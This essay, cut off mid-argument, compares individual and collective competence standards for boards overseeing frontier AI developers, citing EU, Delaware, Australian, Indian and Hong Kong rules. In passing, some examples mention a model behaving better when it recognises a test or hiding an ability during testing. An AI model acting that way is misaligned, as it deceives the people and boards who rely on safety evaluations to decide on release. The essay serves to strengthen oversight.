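# Individual expertise or collective suitability: how to judge whether a board can oversee a frontier AI developer

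## What a board does, and two ways to judge its competence

A board of directors has final authority over a company, except on the few matters that the law reserves for shareholders. It appoints and removes the chief executive, approves strategy, oversees risk and questions the people who run the business. At a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, this work can include judging whether a new model is safe enough to release. Many experienced directors have never worked on anything similar.

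Anyone who wants to make sure a board knows enough can set a standard for each director or check whether the directors know enough between them. The same board can pass one test and fail the other.

### The work of a board

Company law gives boards wide discretion. Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs the many American companies incorporated there, lets a board either manage the business itself or direct the people who do. *The Delaware Way*, a short public explainer from the state, describes the board's duty as to "manage or oversee the management" of the company. At a large company, the board nearly always oversees management rather than running the business itself.

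The OECD, an intergovernmental body, gives a fuller list in its 2023 principles of corporate governance. Directors choose the key executives, monitor them, replace them when necessary and plan for their succession. They review and guide strategy, budgets and large acquisitions. They decide what kinds of risk the company will accept and how much, including risks created by its own operations as well as those from outside. This broad definition of risk suits an AI developer, whose models can harm people who are neither its shareholders nor its customers. Directors also oversee executive pay, conflicts of interest, the accounts and the channel for whistleblowers. Their power over the chief executive probably does most to make their other powers effective, since an executive can ignore questions from someone who has no say over the job.

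Directors also have to challenge management, which means testing a proposal while it can still change. The *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), which Britain's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) writes for listed companies, says that directors from outside management should offer "constructive challenge" and hold executives to account. Directors need competence to do this. The usual causes of bad board decisions listed in the FRC's accompanying *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) include knowing too little to test the assumptions behind a proposal and a habit among managers of bringing matters to the board for sign-off rather than debate.

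A board oversees a company by setting its direction and checking the results, while managers run it from day to day and answer to the board. Suppose an AI developer is about to release a model. Its staff choose which dangerous abilities to test for, run the tests and write up what they find. The directors' job is to ask whether the tests could have missed something, whether the results meet the limits the company set for itself, and who on the staff disagreed. Directors need to know less than the staff do, and the two approaches to competence disagree in large part about how much less.

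Most boards have executive and non-executive directors. ESMA and EBA (2026), the EU's securities and banking regulators, define executive directors as those responsible for effectively directing the business, and non-executive directors as those who oversee management's decisions without executive duties. In Britain and many other countries, both sit on a single board. Under the UK's FRC code, independent non-executives should make up at least half of that board, excluding the chair. Other countries separate them into a management board of executives and a supervisory board of non-executives. EU law uses the term "management body" for either arrangement.

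Non-executives depend heavily on information from the executives they oversee. The OECD notes that they do not normally have the same access to information as the company's managers, and British guidance makes the chief executive responsible for ensuring that they get what they need. A director who knows little about a subject will have trouble noticing what the board papers leave out. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's officers and staff, or on outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. But a director still has to recognise when a question needs an expert, and whether the expert has answered it.

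Boards hand part of their work to committees, small groups of directors who deal with one subject such as audit, pay or risk. The OECD treats committees as support for the full board, which remains responsible for the decisions unless the law provides otherwise. Delaware law lets a board give a committee, even one with a single director, nearly all of its powers, with exceptions such as changing the company's bylaws. When a board has delegated a decision, the knowledge of the few people on the committee matters most, and a test of the full board could miss a gap in their knowledge.

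### Testing each director, the whole board, or both

An individual bar is a minimum of knowledge, skill or experience that every director must meet. A collective test checks whether the board's members together have the knowledge the company needs. A combined rule applies both.

The difference is easiest to see on a grid with a row for each director, a column for each area of knowledge and each director's level in the cells. An individual bar applies to each row, so every director must reach the minimum in each area the bar covers. Under a collective test, every column must have enough directors at the level the company needs.

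Let k(i, j) be director i's knowledge of area j. The individual bar requires k(i, j) ≥ b(j) for every director i and every area j that it covers. The collective test requires that, in every area j, at least n(j) directors have k(i, j) ≥ c(j). A combined rule usually sets b(j) well below c(j), so that every director is literate in a subject and a few are expert in it. If b(j) is near zero, almost any director passes the individual bar. The collective test is much weaker when n(j) is one than when it is four.

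ESMA and EBA have drafted a combined rule for banks and investment firms. Each member of the management body must understand the business and its risks at a level that matches their responsibilities, including areas that a colleague handles but for which all members are jointly accountable. The body as a whole must also cover every area of knowledge that the business requires. The EU regulators call this collective suitability.

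Two details of the draft matter for AI companies. The regulators want a "sufficient number" of members with knowledge in each area to allow a discussion of the decisions, which in practice suggests more than one. They also generally apply the collective criteria separately to the managing and the supervising members, so the executives' expertise does not fill a gap among the people who are supposed to check them. If the best-informed person on an AI developer's board is its chief executive, that person's knowledge would not count toward the expertise required of the supervising members. The text is still a proposal. The EBA (2026) consultation ran until 25 May 2026, and as of July the EBA still listed an earlier version as in force.

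Elsewhere the requirements are lighter. The FRC asks that a board and its committees have a combination of skills, experience and knowledge, but it is specific only about the audit committee, where at least one member should have recent and relevant financial experience. That is about the smallest collective test possible, because one committee member with experience in one area can satisfy it. Delaware's corporation law contains no competence requirement of its own for directors, but it lets a company write qualifications for them into its charter or bylaws. An AI developer incorporated there could therefore adopt a competence standard for individual directors without waiting for a regulator.

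Suppose a frontier AI developer has a board of nine. One director is an AI safety researcher, who studies how AI models go wrong and how to prevent it. The other eight are a former retail chief executive, two investors, a former finance director, a cybersecurity executive, a lawyer who once ran a government agency, a retired diplomat and a university president. All eight are capable, but none could explain how engineers train a model or what a safety test might miss.

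| Rule | What the rule requires on technical knowledge | Result for this board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual bar | Every director has a basic grasp of how models work and fail | Fails: eight of nine fall short |
| Collective test, one expert per area | At least one director knows the subject well | Passes |
| Collective test, enough experts for a discussion | Several directors know the subject well | Probably fails |
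| Combined rule | A basic grasp for all, and expertise somewhere on the board | Fails on the individual half |

The third row is a judgement call. The researcher can explain a technical point to colleagues, but it is hard to call that a discussion if nobody else can say where the explanation might be wrong.

If machine-learning engineers replaced the eight, the result would be reversed. Every director would meet an individual standard for technical knowledge, but the board would fail a collective test because nobody on it had ever raised money or dealt with a government. So neither rule is simply a stricter version of the other, and a combined rule catches failures that either would miss alone.

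A collective test measures the knowledge of everyone who holds a seat on the board, but the group that casts the votes may be smaller. By default in Delaware, a majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present can act for the board. On a board of nine, five directors can therefore hold a valid meeting and three of them can carry a vote, even if the researcher is absent. This is a legal minimum, and few boards would want to decide anything important that way.

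Three tools recur in rules and guidance on board competence. A skills matrix is the grid described above, filled in for a real board. Companies use it to find gaps that the next appointment could fill, though deciding how to score the cells is a separate problem. ESMA and EBA attach a template to their draft. A board evaluation is a periodic review of how the board, its committees and its members perform. The FRC asks for one every year, with an outside reviewer at least every three years at companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized British listed companies. Induction is training for a new director about the company, its risks and the director's duties, and the FRC suggests pairing the newcomer with an executive to speed it up. The matrix suits a collective test, while induction is more useful to those who favour an individual standard, because it can help a new director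 who falls short to meet that standard.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Both approaches require deciding what directors should know about. For a frontier AI developer, these subjects can be sorted into four kinds.

Technical knowledge covers how developers build and test models, and how models fail. A director with some of this knowledge would know, for instance, that good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can detect that it is being tested.

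Security knowledge means knowing how to protect the models and the systems they run on. The obvious target for a thief is a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model.

Policy knowledge covers law, government and the effects of AI on the public. Commercial knowledge covers finance, customers and competition, including what the company would lose by delaying a release while a rival goes ahead.

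The four overlap. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's chapter on safety and security the clearest account up to then of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the binding rules behind the code took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, and the Commission was due to gain powers a year later to demand information, inspect models and order recalls. Whether the company complies is a policy question, but a director needs some technical and security knowledge to answer it.

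Four headings are also broad. ESMA and EBA list fourteen areas that a bank's management body should understand collectively, from accounting to information technology, and the technology entry already includes the requirements of the AI Act. A skills matrix for an AI developer might well need to split "technical" into several columns, because someone who has spent a career making models faster may know little about testing them for dangerous abilities.

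The two approaches are likely to differ most on technical and security knowledge. Companies have long recruited directors from finance, law and government, so a typical board already has several people who can argue about a budget or a new regulation, but it may have only one, or none, who can argue about how a model fails.

### What competence leaves out

A board can have the knowledge it needs and still oversee badly. ESMA and EBA treat knowledge, skills and experience as one part of a director's suitability, and assess integrity, independence and available time separately.

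Integrity is the simplest of these, because nobody proposes to test it collectively. The regulators require good repute and honesty of every member, whatever the size of the bank, and one director's honesty cannot make up for a lack of it in the others. A collective test makes sense for knowledge because directors can share what they know with each other.

The EU draft describes two kinds of independence. A director is "independent" if they have no present or recent ties to the company that could sway their judgement. Only some of the supervising members have to meet that standard. "Independence of mind" is a matter of behaviour, such as questioning executives, challenging colleagues and resisting groupthink. The regulators expect it of every member, but warn that a director without ties may still lack it.

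Requiring independence can make it harder for an AI developer to find competent directors, because a good place to learn how frontier models work is inside a company that trains them. A researcher who left the developer's safety team two years ago might be the best-informed candidate for its board. The FRC lists employment by the company within the last five years as likely to impair a director's independence, and the EU regulators give three years as an example of how far back to look for conflicts of interest. Neither automatically bars such a candidate, but the company would have to weigh the past employment, and a rule on competence doesn't help with that decision.

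The EU regulators judge whether a director has enough time by looking at how many other directorships the person holds, whether they prepare for meetings and take an active part, and whether they could give more time in a crisis. The regulators count induction and training as part of the time commitment, so a director who starts with less knowledge needs to have more time available.

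## The case for requiring competence of every director

The first argument for requiring competence of every director is that each director's vote counts the same whether or not they understood the question. Suppose the nine-member board from the earlier example must decide whether to release a model whose safety report gives mixed results. The safety researcher votes against release. If the other eight cannot follow the report, they have to choose between the researcher and the chief executive on some other basis, such as whom they trust more, and five of their votes are enough to release the model.

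### Votes and duties

Each director also owes legal duties individually. In March 2026, Australia's Federal Court decided a case brought by the corporate regulator, ASIC, against former directors and executives of the casino operator Star Entertainment over the risks of money laundering and crime. The judge wrote that the duty of care "remains personal, and it requires informed human judgment", according to the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026). The Governance Institute of Australia's *What the Star litigation means for directors* explains that directors must still read and understand their papers themselves, even when AI tools help them with the volume. On that view, a director who cannot understand a risk report does not meet the duty just because another director can.

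Despite this language, the court dismissed the claims against all seven non-executive directors, although it found that the chief executive and the chief legal and risk officer had breached their duties, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026). The non-executives could rely on those two officers to raise serious risks, and neither did. Clayton Utz's *What directors and officers need to know about ASIC's Court result* notes that some of the relevant information reached the board, but in appendices or in understated form. ASIC could not point to anything that should have made the directors stop relying on management. The ruling was still open to appeal in March.

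Directors, at least in Australia, must understand the board papers and react to warning signs, which takes far less than expertise. But what a director sees as a warning sign depends partly on what they already know. An informed director would be alarmed to read in an appendix that a model behaved better when it recognised a test, while another might not notice it.

Competence also helps directors challenge management. Suppose staff tell the board that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests. A director with some grounding in the subject will ask who wrote the requests and how hard they tried to get round the refusals, whereas one without it may simply accept the figure as a good result.

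If a board relies on one expert for such questions, that person may miss the meeting, resign or be outvoted. On a nine-member board, Delaware's default quorum is five, so the board would need five experts to be sure that at least one attended every valid meeting. Three directors can carry a vote when only five attend, so it would need seven experts to be sure that at least one was always on the winning side. If every director must meet the standard, then all those who attend a meeting or sit on a committee will have met it.

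A collective test could require a board to have two or three experts, so that the board still has expertise if one is absent or resigns. This is easier than requiring every director to be competent, but three experts on a board of nine still lose a vote if the other six cannot follow their arguments.

Requiring competence of every director also seems harder to satisfy only on paper. A company can pass a weak collective test by appointing one person, or by generously describing someone already on the board. When every director has to qualify, one director's expertise cannot hide another's lack of it. This only works if the test actually measures competence, and the Indian example below raises some doubt that it would.

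### A low bar and a high bar

The argument depends heavily on how much each director should know. A low standard requires basic literacy, meaning that every director can follow a safety report, ask sensible questions about it and tell when an answer has missed the point. Under a high standard, every director would need enough specialist competence to assess the evidence without help.

The arguments from votes, duties and challenge support only a low bar for competence. They don't require a retired diplomat on the board to be able to audit a safety test. A high bar makes sense only if the company's own specialists may be wrong, or under pressure to give a convenient answer, in ways that only another specialist would notice. Even then, the board might need only several specialists. Requiring all nine directors to be specialists makes sense only if the decisions are so technical, and mistakes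 so serious, that the board is better off without any non-specialist votes.

### India's test for independent directors

Since December 2019, India's company law has required a uniform test, which sets a low bar, only of independent directors. Vig (2024), in *Proficiency of independent directors*, found no other country whose company law makes directors sit such a test. Independent directors must fill at least a third of a listed company's board, according to Business Standard's *Wanted, a fit and proper director* (2026), so as many as two-thirds of the directors may never have to take it.

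Anyone who wants an independent board seat must first join a databank run by the Indian Institute of Corporate Affairs, and then has two years to pass an exam. A director can therefore serve and vote for most of two years before passing. The databank's official page, *Self-Assessment Test*, lists company law, securities law, basic accountancy and corporate governance as subjects. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions, according to TaxGuru's *Independent Directors*, and the pass mark is 50%. Candidates may take it as often as they like, with a day between attempts. Someone with a 10% chance of passing each time would have about a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts, if the attempts were independent.

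The government has relaxed the rules since introducing them. In December 2020 it cut the pass mark from 60% to 50% and doubled the time allowed from one year to two, according to the amendment history from ICAI, India's institute of chartered accountants. It also began exempting people after three years of qualifying service instead of ten. Qualifying service includes time as a director or senior executive of a listed company, a larger unlisted company or certain foreign and state-owned bodies. Senior officials of ministries and financial regulators can also qualify if they have relevant experience. In 2021 the government exempted lawyers, accountants and company secretaries with ten years' standing. Since 2022, people removed from the databank for not passing have been able to pay 1,000 rupees for another year to try.

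The exemptions address a reasonable complaint, described in the article *Independent directors and qualifying test*, that people who had been specialists for decades still had to pass the exam. But Moneylife, an Indian magazine, objected that companies caught in major frauds had also had eminent directors with long experience. Under the original ten-year exemption, every independent director of IL&FS, an infrastructure lender that collapsed in 2018, would have been exempt. The objection has some force, because the exemption treats years in the job as proof of the knowledge that the exam is meant to check. However, the exam probably would not have saved IL&FS. Independent directors in several Indian scandals said that they could not see clearly what was happening across a sprawling network of companies, and scoring half marks in company law would not have helped them do so.

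There is little evidence of what the test has achieved. On 19 January 2026 the Independent Director's Databank listed 40,503 registered directors and 25,477 people who had passed. The ratio, 63%, isn't a pass rate, because some of the rest are exempt or still have time to pass. Board members interviewed by Vig saw both good and bad in the test and stressed training and mentoring, but their views cannot show whether boards now oversee companies any better. Comparing directors who sit the exam with those who skip it would be difficult, because the two groups differ in experience, which might itself affect how well they oversee a company.

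An AI developer would need different questions, because the listed subjects don't include AI or cybersecurity. IANS's *SEBI mulls capacity building network for independent directors* (2026) reported in November that the head of India's securities regulator wants to prepare directors better for both areas.

One advantage of an exam is that it is hard to turn against a particular person. A 2026 Indian bill would instead bar anyone from becoming a director unless the board had assessed them as "fit and proper", by criteria that the government could set later. Business Standard reports a fear that someone could misuse the criteria to remove a director. In August a parliamentary committee recommended deleting the clause because it delegated too broad a power, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Joint Parliamentary Committee Report Summary* (2026). An AI developer would face a similar danger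 if its board judged its own members' competence, because a majority could find that a director who kept voting against releases no longer met the standard.

### A board of experts for a government AI project

For AI, the clearest proposal for a high bar comes from *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). It considers a scenario in which the US government has brought the development of AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, into a single project under its control. Hastings-Woodhouse looks for ways to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it would be wise.

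The project would have a civilian-led board of technical experts who could thoroughly assess a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Staff would have to present a safety case before and after the main training run, before the project uses the model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. Each time, work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Congress would make the board's decisions binding, and board members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors.

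The supermajority requirement makes it easier for cautious directors to block a decision. Hastings-Woodhouse does not give the threshold. If it were two-thirds, four members of a nine-member board could block one, instead of the five needed under a simple majority rule, but a lone expert still could not.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the experts to be full members because of the Manhattan Project. In 1945 its Interim Committee, which advised the president on nuclear energy, had a panel of four physicists who were not members and whose recommendations were not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the model of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members must by law be respected experts in nuclear safety. But the Department of Energy must only respond to that board's recommendations, not accept them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules, but the act that established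 it sets no particular level of qualification for its five commissioners. So neither body is a precedent for requiring a high level of expertise from every member and also giving the board binding authority.

Requiring expertise also raises the question of who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a record of machine-learning publications as a qualification to judge catastrophic risk, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts in the field. Familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how respondents perceived the risk, so a competence requirement that tested for it would tend to select directors for their opinions as well as their knowledge. That may be acceptable, but critics of the board's decisions would certainly raise it.

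Even the right experts would often have to judge incomplete safety cases. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody could yet write a full one for models much more advanced than those of 2025. This strengthens the argument for specialists, since it takes skill to see how serious a gap in the evidence is. But Hastings-Woodhouse would also have the board set the level of acceptable risk, and expertise in testing models doesn't equip a director to decide how much danger the public should bear.

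The most obvious difference between a company and the project is that a company's board has more to do. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the project's board, as far as possible, to technical safety, and leave diplomacy and the strategic use of AI to others. A company's board also has other work, and nine safety specialists would be poorly suited to most of it. The nearest equivalent to the project's board in a company is probably a safety committee with binding powers. Its members could all meet a high standard of safety expertise while the rest of the board met a low one.

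Hastings-Woodhouse expects a single national project to keep to its risk limits more easily than companies that fear a less careful rival. A company's board therefore needs more commercial knowledge than the project's board would.

Finding qualified people would also be harder. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president nominate members and the Senate confirm them, as in the nuclear case, whereas whoever controls a company's board seats chooses its directors. A single project would need only one board, but several developers would be competing for the same few specialists. Some of the most likely candidates would have conflicts of interest. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, but METR has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic. A METR employee could hardly join either company's board and keep testing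 that company's models.

### Whom a high bar would exclude

The main objection to requiring competence of every director is that it excludes people who are strong in something else. The retired diplomat may know better than anyone on the board how governments would react to a serious accident, but would fail any demanding test in machine learning. Each field added to the requirement excludes more people. Suppose that one candidate in five is a specialist in any given field, and that skill in one field has no bearing on skill in another. Then only one in 625 is a specialist in all four of the fields that an AI developer needs. If four in five have a basic understanding of any given field, about 41% have it in all four. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how much the share of candidates who qualify depends on the level of skill required.

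The obvious reply is to set the bar at understanding instead of expertise. I think this reply mostly works.

A low bar keeps the diplomat on the board, and it fits the Star judgment, in which the duty of care did not require omniscience. But it gives up part of what the high bar offered, because a director who understands a safety report can ask a good question and still not know whether the answer is right. If two specialists disagreed about whether a model had hidden an ability during testing, eight literate directors would still have to decide which one to believe, though with better grounds than before. The board therefore still needs some experts, and EU and Australian bank rules add a collective test to the individual one.

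Even a modest competence requirement might deter some candidates. *Does personal liability deter individuals from serving as independent directors* found that when an Indian reform increased independent directors' personal liability, their annual turnover rose from 10.2% to 13.9%, mostly through resignations. Liability is a much heavier burden than an exam or an interview, so a modest requirement would probably have a smaller effect.

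A more practical worry is that "understanding" is vague, and a vague standard can be lowered even faster than India's was. A company could make the standard concrete by asking each director, before a vote on a release, to explain in their own words how the test results might be misleading. The safety researcher would have to meet the same standard in the other fields, for example by explaining how a six-month delay would affect the company's cash.

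## The case for judging the board as a whole

The case for a collective test starts with the fact that directors decide as a body. Nobody on the nine-member board can release a model alone, so the board should be judged on how well the nine decide together. They may decide well even if each of them is ignorant about something. HKEX's *Corporate Governance Guide for Boards and Directors* (2026), the Hong Kong stock exchange's guide for listed companies, treats the board as collectively responsible for the company's management, operations and decisions.

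### Dividing the work

An AI developer's board can cover every field it has to deal with, even though no single director masters them all. If specialists are as rare as in the earlier example, where only one candidate in 625 had all four kinds of expertise, nine people picked at random would include at least one specialist in each field about 56% of the time, and at least two in each about 10% of the time. A board that recruits for its missing skills should do much better.

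A collective test is also easier to adapt. Suppose a developer's next model is far better at hacking than the last one, and the board needs more security expertise. Appointing one director with a security background could meet that need, whereas raising the security standard for every director would require all nine to learn more about the subject.

Specialists can then divide the work through committees. A safety committee reads the full test reports, an audit committee reads the accounts, and each tells the board what it found. Hong Kong's duty of care fits this arrangement fairly well. HKEX expects each director to show the skill reasonably expected of someone with their knowledge and experience, so the safety researcher should notice more in a safety report than the retired diplomat does. However, directors who leave the detailed reading to a colleague remain responsible, and they can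 be liable when the company breaks the listing rules in a part of the business outside their role.

The last argument is that requiring the same knowledge of everyone tends to fill a board with similar people, who make similar mistakes. Nine engineers who learned to test models at the same two laboratories might well share a blind spot that a former regulator would not. A standard statistical result shows how much this could matter. Suppose n directors each estimate how risky a release is, with errors that have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ. The variance of their average estimate is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With nine directors, this is σ²/9 if their errors are independent but 5σ²/9 if the correlation is 0.5, which makes their average less accurate than that of two directors with independent errors.

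The formula makes the collective approach look stronger than it is. It assumes that every director's estimate is equally good and that the board averages them. In practice, a director who can't follow the safety report contributes little more than a guess, and boards argue and vote. Similarity is a good argument against requiring nine specialists in the same subject, but it is a weak argument against requiring basic literacy, because most candidates can meet that requirement and it would do little to make a board uniform.

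### Hong Kong's listing regime

Hong Kong has written much of this approach into its stock exchange rules. HKEX consulted on the changes in June 2024, received 261 submissions and published its conclusions that December, according to Charltons' *Overview of HKEX Corporate Governance Consultation Conclusions* (2025). The new requirements took effect on 1 July 2025 and apply to financial years starting on or after that date.

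Some of them are binding and others are "comply or explain", which means a company can depart from them if it publishes its reasons. The table follows the classification in *HKEX Implements Corporate Governance Reforms*, by Wang, Lian and To, three lawyers at Skadden.

| Requirement | Who has to meet it | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintain and publish a skills matrix | The board as a whole | Comply or explain |
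| Review the board's performance at least every two years | The board as a whole | Comply or explain |
| Train every year on five set topics, with no minimum hours | Every director | Binding |
| Complete 24 hours of training within 18 months of appointment | First-time directors | Binding |
| Publish each director's training hours, topics and providers | The company | Binding |
| Assess each director's time commitment and contribution every year | The nomination committee | Binding |

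A company may therefore decline to follow the two provisions on the board's combined skills, while the binding rules mostly concern individuals. This is odd for a regime built around the board as a whole. A likely explanation is that an exchange can count training hours far more easily than it can judge whether a board knows enough.

The matrix has to set out the skills the board has now, how they serve the company's purpose and strategy, and which further skills the board wants. The company must also explain how it plans to acquire those further skills and report the results of earlier plans. This requires more than a list of qualifications, and HKEX tells companies not to repeat the directors' biographies.

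HKEX's example matrix rates the board as a whole and has no row or column for individual directors. It lists areas such as strategy, financial literacy and risk management. For each area, the company describes the skill, says whether it is essential, needed in future or desirable, rates whether the board has enough of it, and gives its plans to fill any gap. HKEX says the matrix is not meant to single anyone out. A reader could learn that the board considers its technical knowledge adequate, but not how many directors have it. HKEX prescribes no format, so a company could add the numbers.

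The example lists AI under "emerging topics", which is reasonable for a property company. A frontier AI developer would have to list it under industry knowledge and split it into several rows.

The performance review also looks at the whole board. HKEX suggests checking whether the board has the right mix of skills, how well the directors work together, and whether management's papers are good enough and arrive on time. The company can run the review itself or hire an outsider, and must disclose the findings and what it will do about them. It may also assess individual directors, but doesn't have to. The nomination committee's yearly assessment partly makes up for this, since HKEX suggests that the committee consider whether each director has made the effort to learn the business. But Charltons explains that the company need not publish the results for each director by name.

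A first-time director has never sat on the board of a Hong Kong-listed company, or has not done so in the past three years. The requirement falls from 24 hours to 12 for those who have been directors of a company listed elsewhere in that period. Even the full 24 hours come to only 80 minutes a month. The training covers the work of boards and directors, legal duties and listing rules, corporate governance and sustainability, risk management, and developments in the company's industry. At an AI developer, only the last of these topics would naturally include how models work and fail. Reading articles and watching videos can count towards the hours, and there is no exam to check what directors have learned.

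Hong Kong requires at least one independent director to have professional qualifications or accounting expertise, according to Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026), a legal guide. This is a test of the board as a whole, since one qualified director is enough to meet it. The British rule that one member of the audit committee should have financial experience works in much the same way.

The UK Corporate Governance Code is much less detailed, but it says that both the board and its committees should have a "combination of skills, experience and knowledge". That includes the small groups that do the detailed work. The Code does not call for a published matrix, but its annual review covers individual directors, whose review is optional in Hong Kong.

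### The first reports

There is very little evidence yet of what the Hong Kong regime has achieved. Companies with a June year-end have already reported under the new requirements, but most of the evidence will come from companies with a December year-end, which Wang and colleagues note will first report in 2027.

One of them is CTF Services, a conglomerate with businesses in insurance, toll roads and construction. Its annual report for the year to June 2026 (周大福創建, *2026年年報*, 2026) describes a policy of considering diversity when deciding on the board's composition and skills matrix. But the company adopted that policy in 2013 and last revised it in February 2025, several months before the regime began. So the reference to a matrix can't show that the new provision changed whom the company appointed or how it looked for candidates.

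The exchange's own figures are too early to show the effect of the 2025 reforms. HKEX's *Annual Review of Issuers’ Reports 2025* (2025) covers reports for the 2024 financial year, and on boards it deals with gender, length of service and the number of seats each person holds. Its findings on other disclosures give some reason for caution. Of the companies reviewed, 99% complied with at least 90% of the specific disclosure rules that HKEX checked, yet HKEX still found boilerplate where managers were supposed to explain the company's results and prospects. Skills matrices could easily become boilerplate too. Chambers sees the 2025 reforms as a move from formal compliance towards a more substantive assessment of boards, which is a fair description of the aim.

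The matrices have a gap to reveal. *不足1%恒生大型股公司董事具AI專長* (李, 2026) reports a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, which found that fewer than 1% of directors at the companies in Hong Kong's main index of large firms had a professional background in AI or cybersecurity. If the boards average ten members, at least nine in ten have nobody with that background. Most of these companies are not AI developers and may not need such a person, and the survey was too early to be evidence against the new regime. It also reported that companies were replacing directors faster because of a new nine-year limit on independent directors' service, which should at least create vacancies.

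Many boards seem to be teaching their directors about AI rather than recruiting experts. *Corporate Governance Trends in Hong Kong and China*, by Russell Reynolds, a firm that recruits directors, notes that no Hong Kong rule requires AI expertise on a board. It describes boards setting up AI committees and teaching their existing members the basics.

### A designated expert, or advisers

American lawyers have given companies similar advice. In *Board Oversight of AI*, an April 2026 memorandum from the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, Gesser, Juergens and Regner give several reasons to hesitate before appointing an AI expert to the board. The other directors may defer to the expert too readily, so management faces less challenge than before. Over time, those directors may also see less reason to learn about AI themselves.

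Both effects are plausible, but the lawyers offer them as possibilities and cite no data. Experiments on how groups use their experts provide better evidence on the first effect. The practical objections are easier to accept. Few people have both deep knowledge of AI and the other qualities that a listed company wants in a director, and many who qualify hold investments in AI companies or have business ties to suppliers. If a board adds an AI expert, people may also ask why it has no expert on cybersecurity or political risk.

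Gesser and colleagues do not tell companies to reject good candidates. They also think that every director should have "baseline AI literacy", which is a low individual bar. So the memorandum supports a collective test less than it first appears to. The easiest way to pass such a test is to appoint one expert in each field, and the lawyers are worried about boards that have a lone expert.

Their alternative is for directors to rely on managers and outside advisers. Under section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law, directors who do so in good faith are "fully protected". A director who relies on outside experts must also reasonably believe that the subject is within the experts' competence. The section also covers reports from the board's own committees, so it supports dividing work among directors as well as delegating it to staff.

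Suppose the head of safety at an AI developer reports that a model is ready for release, the directors accept this in good faith, and the model then helps someone carry out a serious attack. Section 141(e) would give the directors a defence if shareholders sued them for carelessness, but it wouldn't help the victims. A rule about liability for a mistake can't determine how much a board needs to know to avoid making it.

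### When AI is the whole business

The memorandum addresses companies in general, most of which use AI for some part of their work. Gesser and colleagues say that AI is so fundamental that the board needs an expert at only a "very small" share of companies. Frontier AI developers are surely in that group, so the memorandum's general advice should not be used to argue that they can do without experts.

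Some of this reasoning doesn't apply to a frontier AI developer. A retailer's board has to weigh AI against many unrelated risks, so giving a seat to an AI specialist might mean losing someone whose expertise matters more. At a frontier developer, nearly all the main security, legal and commercial risks depend on what the models can do, so a director who understands the models is useful in most of the board's discussions.

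Relying on management is also riskier at an AI developer. A retailer's chief technology officer may be a fairly neutral judge of software bought from another company. But the people who report on an AI model's safety answer to the executives who want to release it, and often helped to build it. Even if they are honest, they may be too optimistic about it.

Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, expects AI tools to narrow the information gap between directors and managers by helping directors analyse and question what they receive. They probably will, and an AI developer's directors will have excellent tools. But a director who asks the company's own model to explain a report on that model's safety is relying on the system under review. Using a rival's model would avoid that problem, but the company would have to be willing to give it the report.

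Outside advisers are a better solution, especially if the board hires them and they report directly to it. They can tell directors things that staff would prefer to leave out. But they have no vote and usually answer only the questions the board asks, and someone on the board has to recognise a poor answer.

The worries about a lone expert also apply to frontier AI developers, and some are more serious there. Candidates who know frontier models well are even more likely to have financial ties to the industry. Directors who know how little they understand the company's main product have good reason to defer to someone, so deference may be stronger too. This suggests appointing several experts rather than none.

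### One strong member

The main objection to a collective test is that one strong member can hide the others' ignorance. On the example board of nine, the safety researcher is the only director who could say what a safety test might miss. The company could still comply by describing technical knowledge as essential and adequate in a matrix like HKEX's.

A test of the whole board can require several knowledgeable members in each field. This covers for absences and resignations, and it also makes the experts more reliable. If a board has three specialists in a field, they can object to each other's mistakes, which would go unnoticed if there were only one. The generalists can then at least see that there is a dispute. They can also defer with more confidence when all three agree, provided that the three did not learn the subject in the same place.

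Three specialists in each of four fields would fill 12 places on a board of nine, unless some directors specialised in two fields. Only eight of the nine directors usually count, because the other is the chief executive, whose expertise should not count towards checking their own proposals. But the fields need not have equal numbers of specialists. Three directors with technical expertise and two each with security, policy and commercial expertise would make nine, so only one of the eight would have to cover two fields. A cybersecurity executive who has also tested AI models could do that. This looks achievable for a frontier developer, given its money and reputation, although it would take deliberate recruitment.

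Even when a board with several experts passes a collective test, colleagues who don't follow the experts' arguments can outvote them. Defenders of the collective approach can respond by proposing that a committee with a specialist majority make the decision. This works only while the full board doesn't interfere, because the directors who created the committee can usually change its members or take back its powers.

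A company could make the objection much easier to check by publishing how many non-executive directors have expertise in each field, without naming them, instead of a single rating for the whole board. But the count would give no information about directors without expertise in a field, and a purely collective test sets no minimum for them.

Hardly anyone defends a purely collective test. HKEX emphasizes the board's combined skills but still expects each director to have a general understanding of the company's business. At a frontier AI developer, that seems to require some idea of how the models work and how they fail.

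## The case for applying both tests, as EU and Australian bank rules do

Bank regulators in the EU and Australia require that kind of basic understanding from every director and also apply a collective test. The EU draft sets out both tests in detail. The Australian regulator initially demanded more of individual directors, but dropped part of that demand after directors objected.

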